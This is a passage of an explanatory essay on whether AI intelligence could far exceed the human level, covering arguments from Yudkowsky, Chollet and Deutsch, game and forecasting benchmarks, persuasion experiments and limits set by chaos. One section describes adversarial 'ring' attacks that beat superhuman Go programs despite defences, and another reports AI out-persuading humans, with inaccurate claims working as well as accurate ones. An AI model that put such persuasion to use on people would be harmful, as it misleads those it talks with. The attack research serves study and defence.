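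## Are humans near the ceiling of intelligence?

Estimates of how far AI could improve usually assume that a mind could be much more intelligent than any person. Davidson and Houlden, for example, allowed for AI that learns up to ten billion times as efficiently as people do, but they guessed most of the numbers behind that figure. The other arguments that intelligence could exceed the human level start from general facts about brains, evolution and computers. Some of them are good, but even if humans are far below the ceiling, the ceiling could still be well short of godlike.

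### Yudkowsky's scale of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, thinks people judge intelligence on too short a scale, which in everyday life seems to run from a "village idiot" to Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he draws a longer scale with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. The two humans almost touch, and the line continues far to the right.

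His reason is that any two people have nearly the same brain design. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky also wrote, supports this with an argument from genetics. If a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. That is too rare for natural selection to favour the separate genes much, so complex abilities tend to spread through a whole species or not develop at all. Einstein's brain may have been unusually well tuned, but it probably had no major parts that other brains lack. If so, we can infer little about how good a mind could be from the gap between Einstein and an average person.

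However, a small difference in design can make a large difference in ability. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, but only humans have walked on the Moon. The smaller differences between people might also matter a great deal. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. We have no unit of intelligence that could settle their disagreement. But the chimpanzee comparison still supports Yudkowsky's argument, because if one modest change in design brought such a large gain, another might too.

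The far right of Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence has much less support. He fills it with planet-sized brains, "galactic overminds" and "the better class of God", mostly from science fiction, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. Mice, chimpanzees and people are evidence that minds can differ enormously, but not that intelligence can reach a godlike level.

### Limits on the brain

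Human brains evolved under limits that computers do not share. A larger head makes birth more dangerous. A brain has to run on about 20 watts, whereas a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes about two billion cycles.

A processor cycle does much less than a thought, so the ratio of ten million exaggerates the possible gain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make a more cautious estimate. They suppose that a transistor switching a billion times a second needs 1,000 operations in sequence to imitate one signal from a neuron. It could then imitate a million signals a second, while a fast neuron sends about a hundred, so the hardware might allow a machine to think 10,000 times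 as fast as a person. Davidson and Houlden assumed that the first AI researchers would be only 30 times as fast as human ones.

Natural selection also did not favour brains for their ability to do science. Yudkowsky points out that our ancestors needed to hunt deer and argue over who got the meat. He notes that mentally multiplying two three-digit numbers takes intense concentration, even though trillions of connections in the brain are active. He adds that evolution never gave animals wheels or steel bones, which engineers can design directly.

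These are strong reasons to doubt that the human brain is the best possible thinking machine, but they don't show how much more a better one could do. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's, but elephants are not more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky's best evidence is that our ancestors' brains kept growing for a few million years despite the drawbacks of larger brains. He infers that extra brain tissue brought increasing benefits. This evidence only covers brains up to human size, and the trend might not continue beyond it.

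*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that self-improvement could stall because each increase in intelligence might require a mind to keep track of more facts and subtler connections between them, until further gains became almost impossible. The essay compares this to rockets, which could hardly reach orbit if the Earth were even moderately larger. But nobody has found a law for minds like the one engineers use to calculate the limit for rockets.

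A useful test from Yudkowsky is whether an argument that humans are near the ceiling would also have shown that humans could not be much smarter than chimpanzees. The claim that smarter brains have more trouble coordinating their parts fails this test. A law that took effect only above the human level would pass, but it would be a coincidence if the limit lay just above the level evolution had reached.

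### Advantages of being digital

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. The last column of the table gives the nearest human equivalent for each.

| Advantage | What it lets an AI do | What people do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books within seconds | Read a few hundred words a minute |
| Processing speed | Think faster, or follow many lines of thought at once | Divide the work among more people |
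| Memory | Work with far more information at once and memorise much of the internet | Write things down |
| Independence from hardware | Move to a better computer | Nothing comparable |
| Exact copying | Produce copies with all the original's skills and memories | Spend decades educating each new person |
| Shared experience | Pass what one copy learns directly to the others | Talk, write and teach |

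Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AIs working together. Including groups matters because memory seems to be the only thing likely to change what a single mind can think about.

Digital minds may also have disadvantages. Genewein and colleagues cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that people form deep and general ideas partly because they communicate so slowly. They can pass on only a few words a second, so they have to work out what matters, a skill that a machine able to transmit everything may never need and so may never learn. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up human ideas, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

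### Does intelligence have a scale?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that minds cannot be ranked on a single line because intelligence is a mixture of many different abilities. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which almost no person could do. Kelly therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

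Chilson and Schwitzgebel take a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They expect even the most capable AI to sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and argue that such failures alone wouldn't show that it lacked outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent IQ test score wouldn't show that an AI was good at anything else.

Kelly is right that intelligence has many parts, but one mind can still be better than another at all of them. If a person scores 5 out of 10 on each of twenty abilities and an AI scores 9 on each, the AI is ahead however anyone weights the abilities. Defining superintelligence as outperforming humans at virtually every cognitive task compares them task by task, so it does not require a single scale. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter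 Lesson* (2023) that arguments about an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only in the "normal fuzzy way" that other concepts do.

Kelly's better argument is that minds, like machines, involve trade-offs and so can rarely be the best at everything. But trade-offs are most severe when resources are fixed. A developer with a data centre could run a thousand specialist programs side by side, each good at something different, which a 20-watt brain cannot do. Kelly's objection is much more damaging to claims about exactly how much smarter than humans an AI could be, such as Wang's warning about a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter.

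### Chollet on environment and civilisation

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argues that improving the brain alone would achieve little, because it is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. He points out that children who grow up without human contact may never acquire language, that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have learned to read, and that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world.

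Chollet also relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that all intelligence is specialised for particular problems and that general intelligence does not exist.

In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky objects that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including a vast number with no patterns in them. The real world has patterns, and some methods find more of them than others. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting coin flips, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

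(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6 that the next flip will be heads. With enough flips, the rule can learn the bias of any coin, so it is more general than a program that always predicts heads with a probability of 73%. A person is more general still. If the flips go heads, tails, tails over and over, a person soon predicts each one correctly, while Laplace's rule learns only that a third of them are heads.

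Yudkowsky puts Solomonoff induction above people in this ordering. It is an ideal method that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the simpler ones. The example is a good answer to the claim that generality does not come in degrees. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the example doesn't show how far above humans a real machine could get.

Chollet's other main argument is that civilisation solves the hard problems. Building an AI takes many people, using books, computers and mathematics that others developed over thousands of years. No individual could do it alone, and he expects no single AI to build a better one alone either. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools.

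Yudkowsky's main counterexample is Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over many generations. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days, and became far better than any human. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people don't combine their intelligence very efficiently.

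AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single system can overtake what civilisation has learned. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program had the exact rules, could play millions of games inside the computer, and always got a clear result. Medical researchers have no such simulator for the human body and have to wait for experiments, so Chollet's argument is much stronger in subjects like medicine. Still, his argument mainly concerns how quickly one isolated AI could progress. Real AI systems begin with much of civilisation's writing in their training data, and large numbers of them could form something like a civilisation of their own.

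### How close are people to the best possible learner?

Chollet later offered a different reason to think humans are near a ceiling. Towell quotes and criticises his argument in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns experience into the ability to handle new situations. This efficiency has a maximum, so he compares raising it to making a ball rounder, not a tower taller. He thinks humans are already fairly close to that maximum. Machines may have more speed and memory, but he counts these separately from intelligence and says people can get most of the benefit from computers and notebooks.

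Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to measure this kind of efficiency, and Towell reports that people score about 85% on it. AI systems used to do much worse, but they have since overtaken people on the original version. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model scored 97.5% on that version. This doesn't refute Chollet, because the model learned from far more data than any person sees in a lifetime.

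The ceiling here is the performance of Solomonoff induction, which Genewein and colleagues describe as making the fewest prediction mistakes on average across all computable worlds. Nobody can run it, so nobody has measured how close people come. Chollet thinks people are nearly there, while Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein wasted most of the evidence he had, but neither has a measurement to support his view.

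Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples but thinks Chollet is wrong that notebooks make up for a limited working memory. A person can write down 500 quantities but can think about only around seven of them at once. If a pattern depends on all 500 together, looking at seven at a time may never reveal it. Towell's example is protein folding, where thousands of parts of a molecule can affect one another at the same time. Biologists tried for decades to predict proteins' shapes with the help of computers, and AlphaFold then did it far better. This is reasonable evidence that a notebook can't always substitute for a larger working memory, although AlphaFold also learned from a large database of known shapes.

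### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind could understand. He compares them to universal computers, each of which can run any program the others can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes people crossed a similar threshold in their ability to create explanations. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but none could have ideas permanently beyond human understanding.

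In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a universal computer, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He said they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was answering Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. In Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), LeCun calls human generality an illusion, because people cannot imagine the problems they are unable to grasp. Webull reports that LeCun then conceded that a brain could in theory compute anything, but said it would be extremely inefficient at most problems.

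That inefficiency could matter a great deal. A leading AI chip can do 10^15 arithmetic operations in about a second, while a person with pencil and paper, doing one operation a second, would need about 32 million years. The person might also finish with the right answer but not understand it, because following instructions doesn't require having an explanation. Universality in computing therefore doesn't establish Deutsch's claim about understanding, which needs a separate argument.

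LeCun's position also allows for intelligence well above the human level. If people are narrow specialists, machines could surpass them at everything humans did not evolve to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, questions whether humans are truly general and still treats superhuman AI as a goal.

Suppose Deutsch is right and the most advanced AI possible has human understanding, perfect memory and a million times human speed. In one day it would do about 2,700 years of thinking. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is a large group of experts working for ten years. If the group had 30,000 members, it would do 300,000 years of work, which the AI would match in less than four months. The AI could well qualify as superintelligent on problems that require only thought. Describing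 its mind as merely faster than a human's may be correct, but it greatly understates what the AI could do.

Vinge doubted that speed would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind would ever reach a human insight if it ran very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years. Deutsch can answer that dogs are below the threshold for creating explanations and people are above it. But this assumes there is only one threshold. A dog could not tell that it was below the human one, and people might also be unable to detect a higher one.

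### Speed and intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, a co-author of Genewein and colleagues' report, distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Genewein and colleagues describe the virtual world he imagines, where digital minds live and keep adding computing power. If the minds and their world sped up together, the inhabitants might notice no change in themselves, but they would see the physical world outside slow down. An outside observer would see the society make centuries of progress in a day, even though no individual in it had become cleverer.

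Thinking faster can improve decisions when the outside world doesn't speed up too. A chess player with three minutes for a move will usually choose a better one if they can think a million times faster. But the improvement may be small compared with the increase in speed. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every possibility could look just under four moves further ahead if it ran a million times faster, counting both players' moves.

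Genewein and colleagues note that just adding compute to this kind of exhaustive search fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess. Most progress has come from better ways of deciding which possibilities to ignore. A very fast mind would have more time to discover such methods, so speed could eventually lead to greater intelligence, but how much greater would depend on how good the undiscovered methods are.

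### How high is the top?

A mind can seem magical to a less capable one without being godlike. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They couldn't have told that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A superhuman AI might likewise find solutions that people couldn't recognise before seeing them work. But an air conditioner still obeys the laws of physics and needs electricity to run.

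The arguments from evolution and from digital hardware compare possible machines with human brains, so they can show only that intelligence above the human level is possible. The best available guide to the upper limit of intelligence is universal AI, which Hutter formalised as AIXI. AIXI starts with every computable world as a hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and revises those weights as it makes observations. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

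AIXI has the best possible average score, but Genewein and colleagues explain that it does not get the highest possible score in every world. An agent designed for one world can do better there because it already knows which world it is in, while even AIXI, the ideal learner, has to spend time finding out and would make mistakes.

Genewein and colleagues warn that the most direct ways of approximating AIXI would need rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady improvements in intelligence. More efficient approximations exist, but nobody has yet turned the theory into a practical large-scale system.

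## How far ahead of humans are machines where it can be measured?

AIXI describes the best possible learner, but nobody can run it against a person. Machines already perform well above the human level on some real tasks, so the two can be compared directly there. Researchers also know what perfect play looks like in a few games, and people match it in some of these but fall far short in others.

### From noughts and crosses to Go

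| Game | Best humans against the best machines | Room left above the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Always a draw | None |
| Checkers | Mostly draws, and humans never win | None |
| Chess | Humans would score about 1 point in 100 games | Unknown, but probably small |
| Go | Humans lose even games but can compete with a head start | Unknown |

Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Most children can learn to play it without mistakes, and even a superintelligence could not beat a child who does.

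Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, yet the best human player, Marion Tinsley, came close to playing it perfectly, losing fewer than ten games in four decades. In 1992 he beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. Chinook's creator, Jonathan Schaeffer, and his colleagues solved the game in 2007 by proving that neither side can force a win from the starting position. Chinook can no longer lose, but a player as good as Tinsley would still draw with it most of the time.

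In chess, people have fallen much further behind. The Elo formula converts a rating lead of D points into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If the lead is 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 99%. The stronger player might win 98 games out of 100 and draw the other two.

Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human chess rating in history, 2,882. The chess program Stockfish is rated about 3,650 on one of the main computer lists, nearly 800 points higher. Carlsen at his peak had a similar lead over a strong club player. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings almost entirely by playing each other.

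Nobody knows the rating of a perfect chess player. In 2011 Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth measured how much players of different ratings lost through inaccurate moves, then extended the trend to a player who lost nothing, which gave a rating of about 3,600. Other guesses go up to 4,000 or more. Stockfish is now rated above 3,600, though on a different rating list.

The best chess programs nearly always draw when they start from the normal opening position, which suggests that perfect play would not score much better than Stockfish. Tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions for this reason. If a perfect player won one game in ten against Stockfish and drew the rest, it would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not force a win against a program that had learned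 to hold the draw.

In Go, the gap can be measured by ratings or by how many extra stones the weaker side needs at the start to make the game even. On DeepMind's rating scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had 3,739 points, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 a year later. That lead of 1,446 points implies that AlphaGo Zero would lose about one game in 4,000 to the earlier version. The program that Ke Jie compared to a god of Go in 2017 lost 89 out of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero the same year.

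The gap looks much smaller when measured in stones. Ke Jie lost to the Chinese program Fine Art in 2018 despite a two-stone head start. In 2019 Lee Sedol won one of two games against the Korean program HanDol with the same head start. Top professionals probably need two or three stones against the best programs today. Before such programs existed, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four against a perfect player. If that guess was right, the best programs are already within a stone or two of perfection, but the professionals were guessing about an opponent far stronger than any they had met.

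Ratings and handicap stones give such different impressions because a rating depends only on who wins. A sprinter who is always 2% faster than her rival would win every race, and her rating lead would grow for as long as they raced. A huge rating lead therefore shows that the stronger player wins very reliably, but that player may play only slightly better.

### How superhuman Go programs lose

A high rating also doesn't mean that a program plays well in every position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program trained only to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateurs can easily beat the attacking program.

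The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The Go program KataGo beats the best humans but loses to an attacking program that amateurs can beat. No set of Elo ratings can describe all three results, because the Elo formula assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A will usually beat C.

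Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding ring positions to its training. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. KataGo needs only about 64 steps per move to play at a superhuman level.

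For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo nearly always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much compute as the defender, won 81% of its games when the defender used 512 search steps. The third defence was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too.

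The defences helped somewhat, especially when KataGo searched for longer. The attackers also had an advantage over ordinary opponents, since they could consult KataGo's network as often as they liked. But people can easily teach a beginner to avoid the trap, while KataGo had not fully learned to after many thousands of practice games. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is partly responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never discover the positions they all misjudge. If so, recursive self-improvement could produce a system that is far better than humans on average but still has weaknesses people can exploit.

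### Forecasting

Outside games, perfect performance is usually unknown, so researchers compare AI with the best people they can find. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expected humans to do particularly well against AI when working in teams with simple automated tools. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls these predictions already false or soon to be.

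In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that AI was still worse at forecasting than the platform's professionals, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Seven months later an AI won its seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had answered questions that would be settled by September, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems came first, second and fifth, and humans third and fourth.

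The best AI forecasting systems combine several language models, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on past events, giving it only the information available beforehand, and adjust it based on how well it does. Human forecasters can't practice this way on events whose outcomes they already know.

Much of the advantage comes from how much work an AI can do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results published in Amharic. According to the essay, AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but judgement matters less when a forecaster has time to look up every relevant precedent. The essay also warns that tournament results are more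 like exhibition matches than strict tests.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a more systematic comparison. It takes some questions from public data and others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best AI systems now match superforecasters, the small group of people with the best forecasting records. On the market questions, one AI ranked above the median superforecaster forecast for the first time.

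However, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026) looked at 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. The leading AI and the superforecasters both came close. They may therefore have similar scores partly because both stay near the price, in which case the scores are weak evidence of how well either would forecast without it. Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, points out in *Not So Fast* that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The objection is valid, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells human forecasts.

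Betting profits can exaggerate AI's lead. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That return was atypical, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and Preseen didn't make the top five in the Metaculus Cup. FutureSearch, which came fifth, had gained 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore looks doubtful but has not clearly failed. AI has caught up with the best individual forecasters sooner than Metaculus expected, but it has not shown a large lead over them. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* reports that no AI laboratory has accepted the company's invitation to a formal contest with superforecasters, who work in teams.

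In a 2015 study described by Hindustan Times, superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Nothing in the Cup's results suggests that AI is that far ahead of superforecasters. Some of the remaining error may be impossible for any forecaster to remove, especially in sport, where leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, as *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out.

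The tests also cover only one kind of question. Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

### Persuasion

The evidence against the second prediction is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The experiment compared their change in rating with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

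| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers (in a later experiment) | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them returned after studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims than before, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

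The AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests its advantage came mainly from the volume of information it could deliver. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

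In Bostrom's terms, the AI in the experiments was closer to a speed superintelligence than a quality one. The difference may not matter much to a campaign that can use the AI at full speed. But it matters for estimating how much further AI could improve, because people can read only so fast, and adding more to each message may soon stop helping.

The AI's influence also had limits. Of the participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. The AI's lead was large, but more than half of the opponents remained unconvinced. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

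In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Giving away a few pence is a small sacrifice, so the experiments don't directly test whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests. They do show that AI is more persuasive than trained humans in short text conversations with strangers. A trusted friend, or a good speaker in the same room, might do better.

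### Mathematics

The most dramatic recent rise in scores is on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch knows the answers to the problems in the hardest section, Tier 4, but has kept most of them private. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch had by then corrected the test and reduced it to 43 problems, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

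An AI that scores near 100% can solve almost every problem on a test, but those problems may be much easier than the hardest in mathematics. Epoch has since built a harder test from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, picked 68 that were important, apparently difficult and still unsolved in August 2026. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

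Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. It disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and cost $218. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five in total, which cost more than $220,000.

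Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems, so the human score in August was zero by definition. Erdős died in 1996, so mathematicians had had decades to work on most of them. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra was superhuman in solving two in under a day each, but it could not solve the other 66 within the limits.

The Lean requirement may make the score too low, because an AI might find a correct proof but run out of money before translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

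It is also hard to tell from a solved problem how far ahead of humans an AI is. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that even a famous problem may turn out to need only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts may take a long time to decide whether a proof contains an important new idea. Until they do, solving one of these problems could mean that an AI thinks more deeply than mathematicians, or that it can try many more combinations of their existing ideas.

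Progress on the list has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies usually announce successes and not failures, so such releases show that AI can solve some very hard problems but not how often it succeeds.

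### METR's time horizon

A test with a fixed set of questions stops being useful once an AI can answer them all. METR tries to avoid this by measuring the length of the tasks an AI can do. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has the AI attempt the same ones. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, however quickly the AI finishes it.

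METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, although METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It could not give a more precise figure because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

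An AI that makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate and has a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed at about 96% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. If it stopped making fatal mistakes, its horizon would be infinite.

That would be a great achievement, but reliability of this kind doesn't require much intelligence. A simple program that adds numbers already has an infinite time horizon for addition, since it would get the right answer however long the sum would take a person. Ord adds that even if an AI had an infinite horizon on METR's tasks, another might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less compute.

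The scale also depends on people being able to do the tasks, because METR can call something a 16-hour task only if it can estimate how long a skilled person would need. A problem no human has solved has no known length, so the time horizon cannot measure how far an AI has gone beyond what people can do at all.

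## Could any intelligence know or predict everything?

Mathematics and physics, unlike comparisons with people, can show some limits on how much any possible mind could know. In 1814 Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at a single moment. If it could also analyse this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as plainly as the past.

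Chaos, logic, the difficulty of some calculations and the need for evidence prevent a real AI from matching the all-knowing intelligence Laplace imagined. Researchers have proved some of these limits, but others are still conjectures.

### Pinball and the growth of errors

Laplace's intelligence needs perfect measurements. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains that in a chaotic system, even a tiny error in the starting measurements grows exponentially until it ruins the prediction. Knowing the present approximately is therefore not enough to know the distant future even approximately.

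Jeffrey Heninger worked through an example for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. A pinball rolls without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm. The gap L between any two disks is at least 5 cm. Suppose that two possible paths of the ball are a tiny distance d apart when they reach a disk. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet it at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions. By the time they reach the next disk, the distance between them is at least

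(2L/R) × d = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If it starts at 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it is

5^12 × 10^−10 m ≈ 0.024 m

This is 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the centre of a disk while the other missed it. Fixing the ball's starting position more precisely wouldn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means its velocity would then be less certain, which would spoil the prediction after a similar number of bounces. No intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than about 12 bounces, however much compute it had.

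Better instruments extend the prediction, but by less and less. A player who knows the ball's position to within a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces. Measuring it 10,000 times more precisely, to the width of an atom, adds only about six more.

### Avoiding and controlling chaos

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball's path for long. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

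A planner needs to predict only what the plan depends on. A farmer who cannot forecast August's rain can still build a reservoir, and a shipping company can buy ships that survive storms it did not foresee. An AI could plan this way too, and it might find safe plans that people have missed.

An AI could also control a chaotic system, so that each prediction has to last only until the next correction. Suppose a machine could photograph the pinball after every bounce and nudge it with a puff of air. If each nudge put the ball within a hundredth of a millimetre of its target path, the error would grow to about a twentieth of a millimetre by the next disk, and the machine could correct it again, keeping the ball between the disks indefinitely. Similarly, a double pendulum swings chaotically if left alone, but engineers can hold it upright by vibrating its pivot very fast.

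To control a system, a machine must keep measuring and correcting it, and must have enough influence over it to do so. This is much easier with a ball on a table than with the world's weather or an economy full of people with their own plans.

Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but that day will probably be warmer than a day in January. But in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even a superintelligence could not recover most of the lost information.

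It is unclear how far this applies to people. Single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson leave open whether a whole brain amplifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions. They suggest that if it does, an AI would find it harder to control someone precisely for a long time. This would only partly protect people from manipulation. Con artists don't know exactly what their victims will think, but they can watch how each victim reacts and adjust their story.

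### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

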